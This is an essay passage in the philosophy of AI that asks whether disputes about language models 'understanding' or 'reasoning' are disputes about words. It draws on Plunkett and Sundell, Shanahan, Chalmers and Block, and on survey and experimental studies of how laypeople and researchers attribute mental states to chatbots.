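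Another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is closer to the case of "understand", which isn't only a matter of where to set a threshold. Two people on a sports radio show argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but only one of them applied the word "athlete" to animals. If they stopped using the word, they would no longer disagree about the horse, but they might still disagree about whether horses deserve the kind of honour given to human champions. Plunkett and Sundell say that such an argument is immediately about the word, and that people bother to have it because of their views about praise.

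Oscar and Callie really disagree, even though they mean different things by their words. These examples weaken one argument for the view that everyone who argues about language models is disputing a single question. That argument assumes that two people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words.

One objection is that people who argue about whether models understand would deny that they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can be wrong about what they are doing in a conversation. That is true, but it makes it too easy to diagnose a dispute as being about a word. Plunkett and Sundell usually claim only that this diagnosis is plausible, and someone who applies it to a particular argument needs evidence that the two sides agree on the facts.

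Disputes between speakers of different languages raise another problem for this view. If an English speaker says that a chatbot understands and a French speaker replies in French that it doesn't, they seem to disagree, but they share no word to negotiate over. A defender could say that they are negotiating over which concept to use for a certain purpose, such as deciding when to rely on an answer, whatever word each language uses for it.

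### What hangs on "real understanding"

Priya says the chatbot understood her trip to Leeds. Tom replies, "That's not real understanding." Suppose they have tested the chatbot and agree that it adjusts the timetable when a train is cancelled, sometimes invents a platform number, and has never waited for a train. Tom may then be proposing that they reserve the word "understanding" for something more like a traveller.

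An objection that depends on the consequences of using the word would suggest that he is negotiating. If he stops objecting once Priya agrees that travellers should check the platform, his concern was about trust. If he would object whatever people did with the word, he may have a theory of what understanding is, as Searle did.

Trust is the consequence with the most direct evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, who found that people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to accept its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused the trust, since good advice could have produced both. But it suggests that "it understands" and "it feels" have different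 practical effects, so a campaign against all mental words could partly target the wrong ones.

Responsibility may also depend on wording. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor's finding that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide the blame for harm between the system and its creators. Wording may also affect who gets credit for a success. Saying that a model "reasoned its way" to a counterexample in geometry makes the model sound like the discoverer, while saying that mathematicians "found the counterexample with a model" makes the mathematicians sound like the discoverers.

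Whether an organisation deploys a system can also depend on how a word in its rules is used. In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, a city requires every new development to include a certain amount of "usable open space", and a developer has counted the patch of grass behind a dumpster. Whether the building goes ahead depends on whether the planners count that grass as usable. Similarly, if a hospital allowed only someone who understands a patient's history to change a prescription, its use of an AI system for that task would depend on whether the system counted as understanding the history.

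### Shanahan's case for caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, made an influential case for using this vocabulary carefully. He accepts that people often use mental words about machines harmlessly. Someone who says her watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed doesn't treat the watch as having a mind, so the shorthand misleads nobody. Researchers can likewise use "belief" as shorthand for a mechanism they have defined precisely. But Shanahan worries that this usage is harmless only while everyone recognises the shorthand, and that people stop recognising it when a system converses convincingly.

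Shanahan compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, who is human, tells his friend Alice that he thinks it's Burundi. He knows that Alice is asking, he wants to inform her, and he could check a map or argue the point with someone. BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, also answers Burundi. Alice may say that they both knew the answer, but the word "knew" leads her to expect the same things of BOT as she does of Bob. BOT cannot check its answer against the world, and Shanahan holds that it does not understand what Alice wanted to know.

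Part of Shanahan's argument resembles Ryle's charge of a category mistake. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. Shanahan applies the charge only to the bare model, without the chatbot program around it. He says it makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, though he thinks one as simple as BOT does not.

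Shanahan found reasoning harder to settle. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean, so a model's lack of contact with squirgles is no reason to deny that it reasons about them. People trust a theorem-proving program because the process that produces each step follows the logic of the problem. Shanahan hesitated to say that language models reason because nobody had shown this about them. Later experiments with chains of thought bear on that question.

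Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects a reductionist reading of his 2022 paper. Many readers took him to be saying that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. He explains that "Language models do not literally have beliefs" was short for the claim that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he had already explained that by asking whether something "really" has a property, he meant whether "we still want to use the word" once we know more about the thing. He also regrets a sentence that seemed to rule out calling models intelligent.

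Shanahan's position shifted in one respect. In 2022 he advised people to be just as cautious about robots that contain language models as about chatbots, because those robots used language in such limited ways. By 2024 he was emphasising that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities. He suggests that "belief" has its original use in situations like one where someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. One that takes in images, retrieves web pages or runs code comes closer, and one that controls a robot comes closer still. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) wrote that current models are "surely more than" stochastic parrots, but found little reason to take seriously a model's claims to be conscious.

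A chatbot might check a live timetable, find that the 7.30 isn't running and change its advice. By this standard, "it believed the train was running" would describe that chatbot better than "it knew" described BOT. Treating the question as one about words is useful because the answer can change as the systems do.

### One word, two audiences

Shanahan feared that readers would take a technical abbreviation at face value. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that the field benefits when they do. A word is polysemous if it has several related senses, and they call polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from the ambiguity. For example, an AI researcher gives "reasoning" a narrow technical sense, but readers supply the everyday one, which makes the work sound more impressive. If a critic objects that the system doesn't reason, the researcher can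 point to the technical definition. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

One of their examples is the 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues describe a chain of thought as a series of "intermediate natural language reasoning steps". They caution that although the method imitates human thinking, "this does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'". But the paper's title, "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", uses the word without quotation marks or a caveat. Later technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 presented chain of thought as a source of better reasoning, and the Qwen3 model has a setting called "enable thinking". Many more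 people will see the title and the setting than will read the caveat.

LaCroix and colleagues think Wei's group is responsible for the misunderstanding because it was foreseeable and a less loaded term was available. They don't accuse the group of intending to deceive anyone, but they deny that scare quotes or a footnote disclaimer remove the responsibility.

The example shows a gap between a title and a caveat more clearly than it shows a retreat, because Wei and colleagues published the two together, before anyone had challenged them. The charge also assumes that the everyday sense of "reasoning" is the misleading one. Cappelen and Dever would say that the title was true as ordinary readers took it, and that the caveat was too cautious. So the pattern alone can't show that a word is wrong for a system. Unlike Oscar, who has to argue with Callie about the chilli, the person using the word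 has avoided having to defend it, and that is still a fair complaint.

Critics of AI can benefit from the same ambiguity. Many people hear "stochastic parrot" as a claim that language models have no real abilities, and this broad reading makes the phrase memorable. Freire and colleagues call it a misunderstanding. They say the phrase warned against inferring understanding from fluency and did not deny that models learn internal structure. Critics can defend this narrower claim more easily.

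### Four ways to change the vocabulary

People who think the present vocabulary misleads have proposed several remedies. The table applies them to the Leeds timetable.

| Remedy | What someone might write | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid mental words. | "The output contained a departure time that fitted the meeting." | This would be equally true of a lucky guess. |
| Define them. | "It understood the request, meaning that it corrects the timetable when the details change." | Readers may remember the word and forget the definition. |
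| Coin new words. | "It *plonned* the morning", with an account elsewhere of what plonning is. | Nobody knows what to expect until they have learned the word. |
| Mark the old words. | "It quasi-understood the request." | Readers may hear "quasi-" as "not really". |

Bender and Inie favour avoiding the disputed words, and so do LaCroix and colleagues, who revive McDermott's advice to give programs colourless names. Freire and colleagues report that Kambhampati and colleagues propose calling a chain of thought "intermediate computations". But substitutes can carry their own assumptions. Critics of the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements have offered "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit". A mirage misleads the person who sees it, a confabulator has a faulty memory, and a bullshitter doesn't care about the truth, so each word suggests a different account of what went wrong.

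Defining a familiar word is normal in science. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of "chance", an everyday idea that statisticians replaced with the exact concept of a probability measure because it suited their work. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a good replacement should be similar to the original concept, exact, fruitful and simple. These requirements can conflict. For example, "scores above 80 per cent on a timetable test" is an exact definition of "understands timetables", but it would cover a system that had memorised the test.

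Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words, on the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with an M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered. They also tried teaching a language model new words by adding entries to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represented those entries. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

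Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in ordinary English wouldn't do as well as a new word. If we had no word for a house, we would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat". Their approach suits concepts that we don't have yet, such as the chess ideas that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters. It helps less with Priya and Tom, who already have a word and disagree about whether the expectations that come with it are justified. A new word would come with no expectations until people had used it for a while.

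Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The prefix leaves open whether the belief is real, so people can discuss what a chatbot will do next without settling that question. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. To Congdon, ELIZA and a modern model seem to differ in more than degree, and he thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

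Chalmers can accept that we may have to decide eventually, since his terms only postpone the question. He can also distinguish the two chatbots by how well the interpretation works. Treating ELIZA as curious lets us predict its next question and little else, whereas treating a modern chatbot as having understood a journey lets us predict how it will respond to dozens of changes of plan. But the prefix "quasi-" is neutral only by definition. When people are negotiating whether to say "understands", a writer who says "quasi-understands" may appear to have conceded the point to Tom.

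### What avoiding mental words can hide

The case for avoiding words like "understand," "reason" and "plan" focuses on readers who expect too much of AI systems, but a description can also lead people to expect too little. "It generates likely text" is as true of GPT-2 as of a current model, so it doesn't help anyone predict which of them could rearrange a trip after a train is cancelled. A company that thinks of its new assistant as autocomplete may give it access to the payroll without asking what it could do there.

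Comparisons with familiar tools have the same weakness. Freire and colleagues discuss comparing a language model to a library, which rightly draws attention to the human writing that the model depends on. But they also report Harvey Lederman's objection that models, unlike libraries, transform information and combine it in new ways. They conclude that mental words can be useful shorthand if the writer makes clear how much she means by them. Shanahan similarly concedes that if someone tells a colleague that ChatGPT knows her profession but thinks she wrote some unfamiliar paper, the colleague can make sense of what the chatbot says next. Saying this is also easier than describing the strings that the model's weights predispose it to produce.

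Trusting a system too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. Freire and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant while they solved reasoning puzzles. People with access to accurate advice did better than those without an assistant, and people with access to faulty advice did worse. Wording that led everyone to ignore the assistant would have protected people from the faulty advice but also deprived others of the accurate advice. Shaw and Nave didn't vary how they described the assistant, so their results can't show how much difference the wording makes.

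### How reasons can settle a negotiation

People who disagree about how to use a word can do more than state their preferences. Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture, in which one side counts only pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage. The two sides may mean different things by "torture", but one definition can still be better for deciding how to treat prisoners.

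The view that the dispute is about how the words should be used doesn't explain what makes one usage better than another. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values, and that an account of such disputes needs stronger commitments about value. Her objection is a good reason not to treat this view as settling the dispute. If Tom and Priya find that they are negotiating over how to use a word, they still have to argue for their proposals.

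Some of their arguments will rest on facts. For example, Tom may say that the word "understands" makes travellers stop checking the platform. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of travellers the same chatbot, described to one group as understanding their plans and to the other as predicting text, and counting how many in each group miss their trains. If the two groups did equally well, this argument would fail.

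Tom also has to apply his standard consistently, and so does Priya. If Tom says that nothing understands a timetable unless it has waited on a platform, he must either deny that a clerk who has never travelled by train understands one or choose a different condition. If Priya says that presenting a correct timetable is enough for understanding, she must accept that a printed sheet understands it too, so she will probably want to add that the chatbot can adjust the timetable.

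A usage can also be better because it groups things that behave alike. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) cites astronomers' redefinition of "planet" as an example of deliberately revising a concept. The astronomers looked for a definition that would serve astronomy, and people can criticise their choice on those grounds. If systems that handle a cancelled train also tend to handle a changed meeting and a missing ticket, one word for all these abilities will help people predict what such a system can do. Separate words would be more useful if the abilities turn out to be unrelated.

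The best usage may vary with the setting. Plunkett and Sundell find it plausible that "fish" should mean one thing in biology and another on a menu. Priya and Tom could both be right if she tells a friend that the chatbot understood her and he keeps the word out of a safety certificate. If the company then quotes Priya in an advertisement for software that dispatches ambulances, Tom has a reason to object that he didn't have when she was talking about her train.

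## What laypeople and researchers mean when they say a model understands

Priya tells a friend that a chatbot understood her plans, and a linguist writes in a journal that it understood nothing. Psychologists can help determine whether they mean the same thing by "understood", because people who mean the same thing by a word usually change their minds about whether it applies for similar reasons. The four diagnoses of the dispute therefore lead to different predictions about what speakers will do.

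| Diagnosis | What should happen when users and researchers learn something new |
|---|---|
| They are disputing one question. | The same facts about the model lead both groups to withdraw "it understood". |
| They use the word in different senses. | For example, a wrong timetable changes the users' answers, and a fact about internal structure changes the researchers'. |
| They are answering different questions, as Ryle might say. | Users who learn how the model computes its output go on saying that it understood. |
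| They disagree about how people should use the word. | People change their answers when more depends on the word, even if they have learned nothing new about the model. |

These predictions don't hold in every case. The two doctors with rival theories of malaria mean the same disease, but the one who blames bad air would ignore the blood test that convinces the other. People can also respond to the same evidence but mean different things. If a system can't handle a new time, Dr Benchmark may say it doesn't understand because its score has dropped, while Dr Decode may say so because the failure suggests that it only has a table inside.

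### What users attribute to chatbots

Early surveys concentrated on consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a study of 300 US residents in 2024. Only a third ruled out that a language model has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers said that non-experts don't understand this concept as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. The respondents may therefore have had something different in mind from the researchers.

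*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also covers reasoning, planning and knowing. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for each of 20 mental states from 1 (none) to 100 (a great deal). The ten capacities that the researchers grouped as "intelligence" averaged 59, while the ten grouped as "experience", such as fear, hope and guilt, averaged 12. On a separate question about consciousness, 43 per cent chose the lowest rating.

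Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, found a similar gap. In November 2024 they asked 470 US adults with no specialist knowledge of AI or computing to rate LLMs on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12. Respondents who thought reasoning required feeling should have rated both cognitive and emotional capacities low, so most apparently don't think it does.

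These ratings don't directly measure understanding, which wasn't among Colombatto and colleagues' twenty capacities or the ten that Allison Chen and colleagues reused in an August 2025 follow-up study. The longer list did include "understanding how others are feeling", but that is closer to empathy than to understanding a question about trains.

We also can't assume that people who say a chatbot knows something would say it understands it. Experimental philosophers, who test how people apply everyday concepts, have found that people expect understanding to be deeper than knowledge. They may accept that someone with a shallow grasp of an explanation knows why something happens, but hesitate to say she understands why. Priya might likewise say the chatbot knew the 7.30 went to Leeds without saying it understood why she needed that train.

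Chen's team also grouped capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together across participants, and knowing and believing surprisingly fell into different groups. "Knowing things" and "reasoning about things" were grouped with "doing computations", while "holding beliefs" and "having thoughts" were grouped with "having free will" and "being self-aware", in the group that averaged only 1.75.

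This complicates Cappelen and Dever's argument that models have beliefs because they know things. Many users seem to accept that models know things but not that they hold beliefs. These users may be using "know" in a weaker sense than philosophers do, as when people say that a phone knows where it is. But "holding beliefs" may also have made them think of religious or political convictions. The researchers could have checked this by asking whether the model believes that Paris is in France.

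### Whether learning how a model works changes the answer

Before giving their ratings, most of Chen's participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, which the researchers based on Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group watched no video.

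The machine video did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. This fits Ryle's approach, which suggests that people don't treat an account of the mechanism as a rival to the everyday description. The support is weak, because most participants presumably already knew that a chatbot was a machine, and a short video may not have told them anything that seemed relevant. People who watched any of the videos gave much the same ratings on average as those who watched none, but they were more confident in them (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47).

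The companion video did raise ratings. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers had seen no new evidence of what models could do, so their idea of what reasoning is may be easy to influence, or they may have believed the narrator.

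In the follow-up study, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Some of Theta's replies were contradictory. For example, one included the claims that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on these replies. Explaining the mechanism can therefore make people more careful without making them give up mental words. Priya could learn how the chatbot works, start checking the platform and still say that the chatbot had understood her.

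*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a stronger test, in which 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day. Half of them said it had its own agenda. The researchers then revealed the goals they had programmed into it. All 22 came to see Day differently, but they still said things like "Day wanted depth". Some also described feeling guilty after trolling it, which suggests that more than a habit of speech was involved. But once they knew about the programming, they may have started using "wanted" as shorthand for what the researchers had designed Day to do.

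Some of the people who make the boldest claims about AI models are not laypeople but know a good deal about the technology. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's LaMDA model was conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that few if any experts agreed with him, and one engineer's view is little evidence of what engineers in general believe.

People also use mental words that they don't endorse. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while admitting that the systems have none. They do this most when a system produces language and responds to what they write. The charitable reading is that at least some of these users are speaking figuratively, since taken literally they contradict themselves. If so, researchers who count mental words will overestimate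 the number of attributions.

### What users say when they explain themselves

Interviews let people explain what they meant. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used a chatbot at least once a week. CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026) describes the participants as relatively early adopters who also followed current events, so they don't represent the public. The interviewers watched them use chatbots and asked them to think aloud.

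Many participants in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* talked about what a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". According to the report, some were clearly using these words as a mental shortcut, but others who used them also misunderstood how chatbots work. They assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the articles it linked to, so they trusted its answer to reflect those articles accurately and rarely opened them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

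So two people can say "it understood the article" and mean different things. One means that the summary looks sensible. The other also means that the chatbot went through the article and that its summary can be trusted. An engineer could show that this is false in a particular case, so the second person's everyday description can conflict with the scientific one.

CNTI's researchers write that chatbots produce answers from patterns and algorithms, "not based on reasoning". But using algorithms doesn't rule out reasoning, and a user who says that a chatbot reasoned may not be denying that it uses them. If researchers count how many interviewees have misconceptions, the result will depend partly on what the researchers mean by "reasoning".

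The mistakes often concern where the text comes from. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up what people have stored there. Lin cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it. Someone who thinks this way may say "it understood my question" and mean roughly that it found the relevant text, which is less than Cappelen and Dever assume users mean.

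Technical vocabulary is one source of these everyday theories. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) reports that focus group participants built their theories of how chatbots work by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying the chatbots out and comparing them with familiar objects. A user who hears "machine learning" may conclude that the machine learns from her as a pupil would, and then expect it to remember a correction next week. It is harder to treat users and researchers as two groups with separate vocabularies when users take words from researchers and supply their own meanings.

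People also use mental terms for AI systems that don't hold conversations. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The participants ascribed various "mental states" to it when trying to explain why a picture came out as it did. People can use mental terms to attempt an explanation when they have no better one.

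### What researchers say

The best-known survey of experts took place in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that, of the 480 people who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed.

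The statement is about what some possible model could do, so people could agree with it without believing that GPT-3 understood language. Because it covers only models trained on text alone, someone could reject it and still think that a model trained on images and sound would understand. It also requires understanding only in "some non-trivial sense", so Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could both agree with it, each in their own sense. Another researcher might disagree because she thought that any sense a text-only model could satisfy was trivial.

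Researchers don't reliably know what their colleagues think, either. Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents to predict how the rest of the field would answer, and the respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought benchmarks were useful. A researcher's claim about what "the field" means by "understanding" should therefore rest on more evidence than her own impression.

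A later survey of 303 researchers in several fields, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), found that 29 per cent of them considered current systems intelligent. The criteria they favoured most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. The first two concern what a system can do in new situations, and a user could test them by telling the chatbot that her train has been cancelled. Feeling was not among the leading criteria, so in this respect the researchers resemble the members of the public who rated chatbots high for reasoning and low for hope and fear.

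The public's 59 out of 100 for "intelligence" can't be compared directly with the researchers' 29 per cent, because the first is an average rating and the second is a share of people. Someone who rates a chatbot's intelligence at 59 might well say no if asked whether it is intelligent. The surveys also took place about a year apart, and models had changed in the meantime.

In the experiment reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read passages of models' written reasoning and answered multiple-choice questions about which steps depended on which. They got 29 per cent right on average, slightly better than chance, and nobody reached 50 per cent. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than the rest, and neither did frequent users of AI. The experiment measured how well people read such text, and doesn't show what they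 mean by "reasoned". But it suggests that a scientist's impression that a model reasoned from one step to the next may be no better as evidence than a lay user's.

Claims about whether researchers speak literally still rest mostly on argument. Grzankowski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no systematic study of what scientists mean when they attribute mental states to language models.

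### What questionnaires leave out

Researchers who ask "To what extent is ChatGPT capable of reasoning?" have chosen the word "reasoning" for their participants, who can answer 1 or 80 but can't answer "in the way a calculator does". The researchers will record the same 60 from a participant who is fairly sure that ChatGPT reasons as people do and from one who is certain that it does something 60 per cent as good.

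People also readily describe things in mental terms. Freire and colleagues recall an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched moving triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Presumably few of them thought that a triangle could be afraid. Politeness also makes it harder to infer what people believe. CNTI's interviewees gently scolded chatbots for wrong answers and gave them another chance, but a person can be courteous to a machine without a theory about its mind. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* allows that some talk of chatbots' minds is role-play, but suggests that many users mean it sincerely. We can't identify those users from a rating alone.

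One remedy is to watch what people do. Colombatto and colleagues let participants revise their answers to questions about countries' populations after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Yet they were no more willing to take its advice, and perhaps slightly less. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) argues more generally that people's remarks, reaction times and questionnaire answers all fit more than one account of what they believe about a robot.

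Averages can also hide disagreement among laypeople. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's reply made some people more inclined to think the chatbot was conscious and others less inclined. If judgments of understanding vary the same way, there may be no single lay meaning to compare with the researchers' meaning.

### A study that could decide

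Users rate chatbots' feelings very low, and many keep describing chatbots in mental terms after learning how they work. Both findings count against the popular account that the public thinks chatbots have feelings while scientists know they only compute. There is some sign that the two groups share a core meaning, since users who credit chatbots with reasoning and researchers who set criteria for intelligence both seem to care about what a system can do. The division between knowing and believing, and the interviewees who thought that "understood" implied "read", suggest that meanings still differ in part, both among users and between users and researchers. But none of these studies put the same question about understanding to both groups and then varied the evidence.

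A better study could show users and language researchers the same conversation about the ten o'clock meeting in Leeds and ask whether the chatbot understood the request. Each person would then read one of four further facts, chosen at random: that the chatbot gave the same timetable after the user said the train was cancelled, that changing its internal record of the meeting time did not change its answer, that it was trained only on text, or that it had no experiences. Everyone would then answer the question again and explain any change.

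A researcher might withdraw "it understood" because she takes the fact about the internal record as evidence that the chatbot will fail on other journeys. The experimenters should therefore tell some participants that it had already handled hundreds of altered journeys correctly. If researchers still withdrew the word and users didn't, the two groups would probably have different requirements for understanding. If both groups responded the same way, that would favour a shared meaning.

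People with different requirements for understanding could still hold rival theories of one thing, as with the two doctors. So each participant should also read the opposite verdict from someone who had the same facts, and say whether one of the two must be mistaken or both could be right. People who think both could be right are treating "understood" as having more than one sense. To test for a dispute about usage, the experimenters could tell half the participants that a rail company would let the chatbot rebook passengers without supervision if enough people said it understood. If those participants were stricter than the others but made the same predictions about what the chatbot would get right, their answers would partly be about when people should use the word.

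## Whether failures and inner workings can refute a claim of understanding

Suppose an engineer tells Priya that the chatbot's internal record of her meeting time had no effect on the timetable it gave her. If she then takes back "it understood my question", she is treating a fact about the mechanism as evidence against her everyday description. That would be hard to explain if the two descriptions were wholly separate. Ryle's auditor could not show that the student had misread a library book by citing prices. Priya might also take her words back after watching the chatbot fail on a similar trip, with no evidence about its inner workings. Whether she would be right depends on what "understood" implies. Critics of language models have used both kinds of evidence.

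### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He argues against a refined version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging typed messages with both. Block thinks human judges are unreliable, because simple programs such as ELIZA can fool them and because they may be prejudiced against an intelligent machine with an odd style. The version he argues against therefore has no judge, and counts a machine as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

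Block then imagined a machine that satisfies this definition by looking everything up. Its programmers list every possible conversation that fits into an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. If Priya told this machine that the operator had cancelled the 7.30, it would reply correctly, because it has stored a conversation in which she writes exactly that. It could respond correctly to any change of plan within the hour, yet it seems to understand nothing. Chen and colleagues note that this example fits current worries about "mere retrieval" better than Searle's Chinese room does.

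Block's argument rules out some mechanisms without requiring any particular one, so a machine need not work as people do to be intelligent. He imagined that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their psychology works on quite different principles from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to conclude from this that they had never been intelligent.

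If he is right, a fact about how a system works can refute a claim that no test of its behaviour could refute. A user would be wrong to say that the table "understood my question", though it would still be true that it gave them the right trains.

### What a follower of Ryle can answer

The course notes *Ryle and Behaviorisms* quote Ryle as writing that when we describe people as exercising qualities of mind, "we are referring to those overt acts and utterances themselves". This seems to commit his followers to saying that Block's machine understands. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that they can avoid this conclusion. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The machine gives only answers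 that its programmers chose in advance, so any wit in the conversation is theirs.

This reply keeps the idea that understanding shows in what one says and does, but it makes the two descriptions less separate. Priya couldn't tell from the conversation alone that the programmers had written all the replies, yet that fact would defeat her claim. Block's defenders can also imagine that the table came about by a freak accident, so there are no programmers to credit.

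A follower of Ryle can add that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^200 were a sensible conversation, the table would need 10^200 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block can reply that he was arguing about what intelligence is, so the table only has to be conceivable. But the size matters for judging real chatbots, because a model with a trillion weights has no room for such a table and must produce many of its replies in some other way. It may still have memorised the answers to common questions, and critics can ask how much of its performance depends on those.

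### The argument from failures

Grzankowski and colleagues introduce this kind of criticism with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor begins to suspect that she has memorised his questions. They set out the corresponding argument about language models in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should perform reliably on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
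2. The model fails on a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes.

A failed test changes how confident we should be that a student understands, and the size of the change depends on what else could explain the failure. Suppose that of 1,000 students with good marks, 800 understand arithmetic and 200 have memorised the tutor's questions. If 5 per cent of those who understand and 95 per cent of the memorisers fail another teacher's test, the failures will include 40 students who understand and 190 who don't. A student who fails then has only a 17 per cent chance of understanding arithmetic. But if the room were so noisy that half of those who understand failed too, the chance would be 68 per cent.

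Grzankowski and colleagues reply to critics by looking for factors that, like noise, interfere with a model's use of its abilities. They use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge and abilities a system has, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem with perception. The miscounting refutes the claim that the model can be trusted to check spelling, but not the claim that it understands what a strawberry is.

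They also point out that people make predictable mistakes without losing their claim to understand. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the man's injured son, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly.

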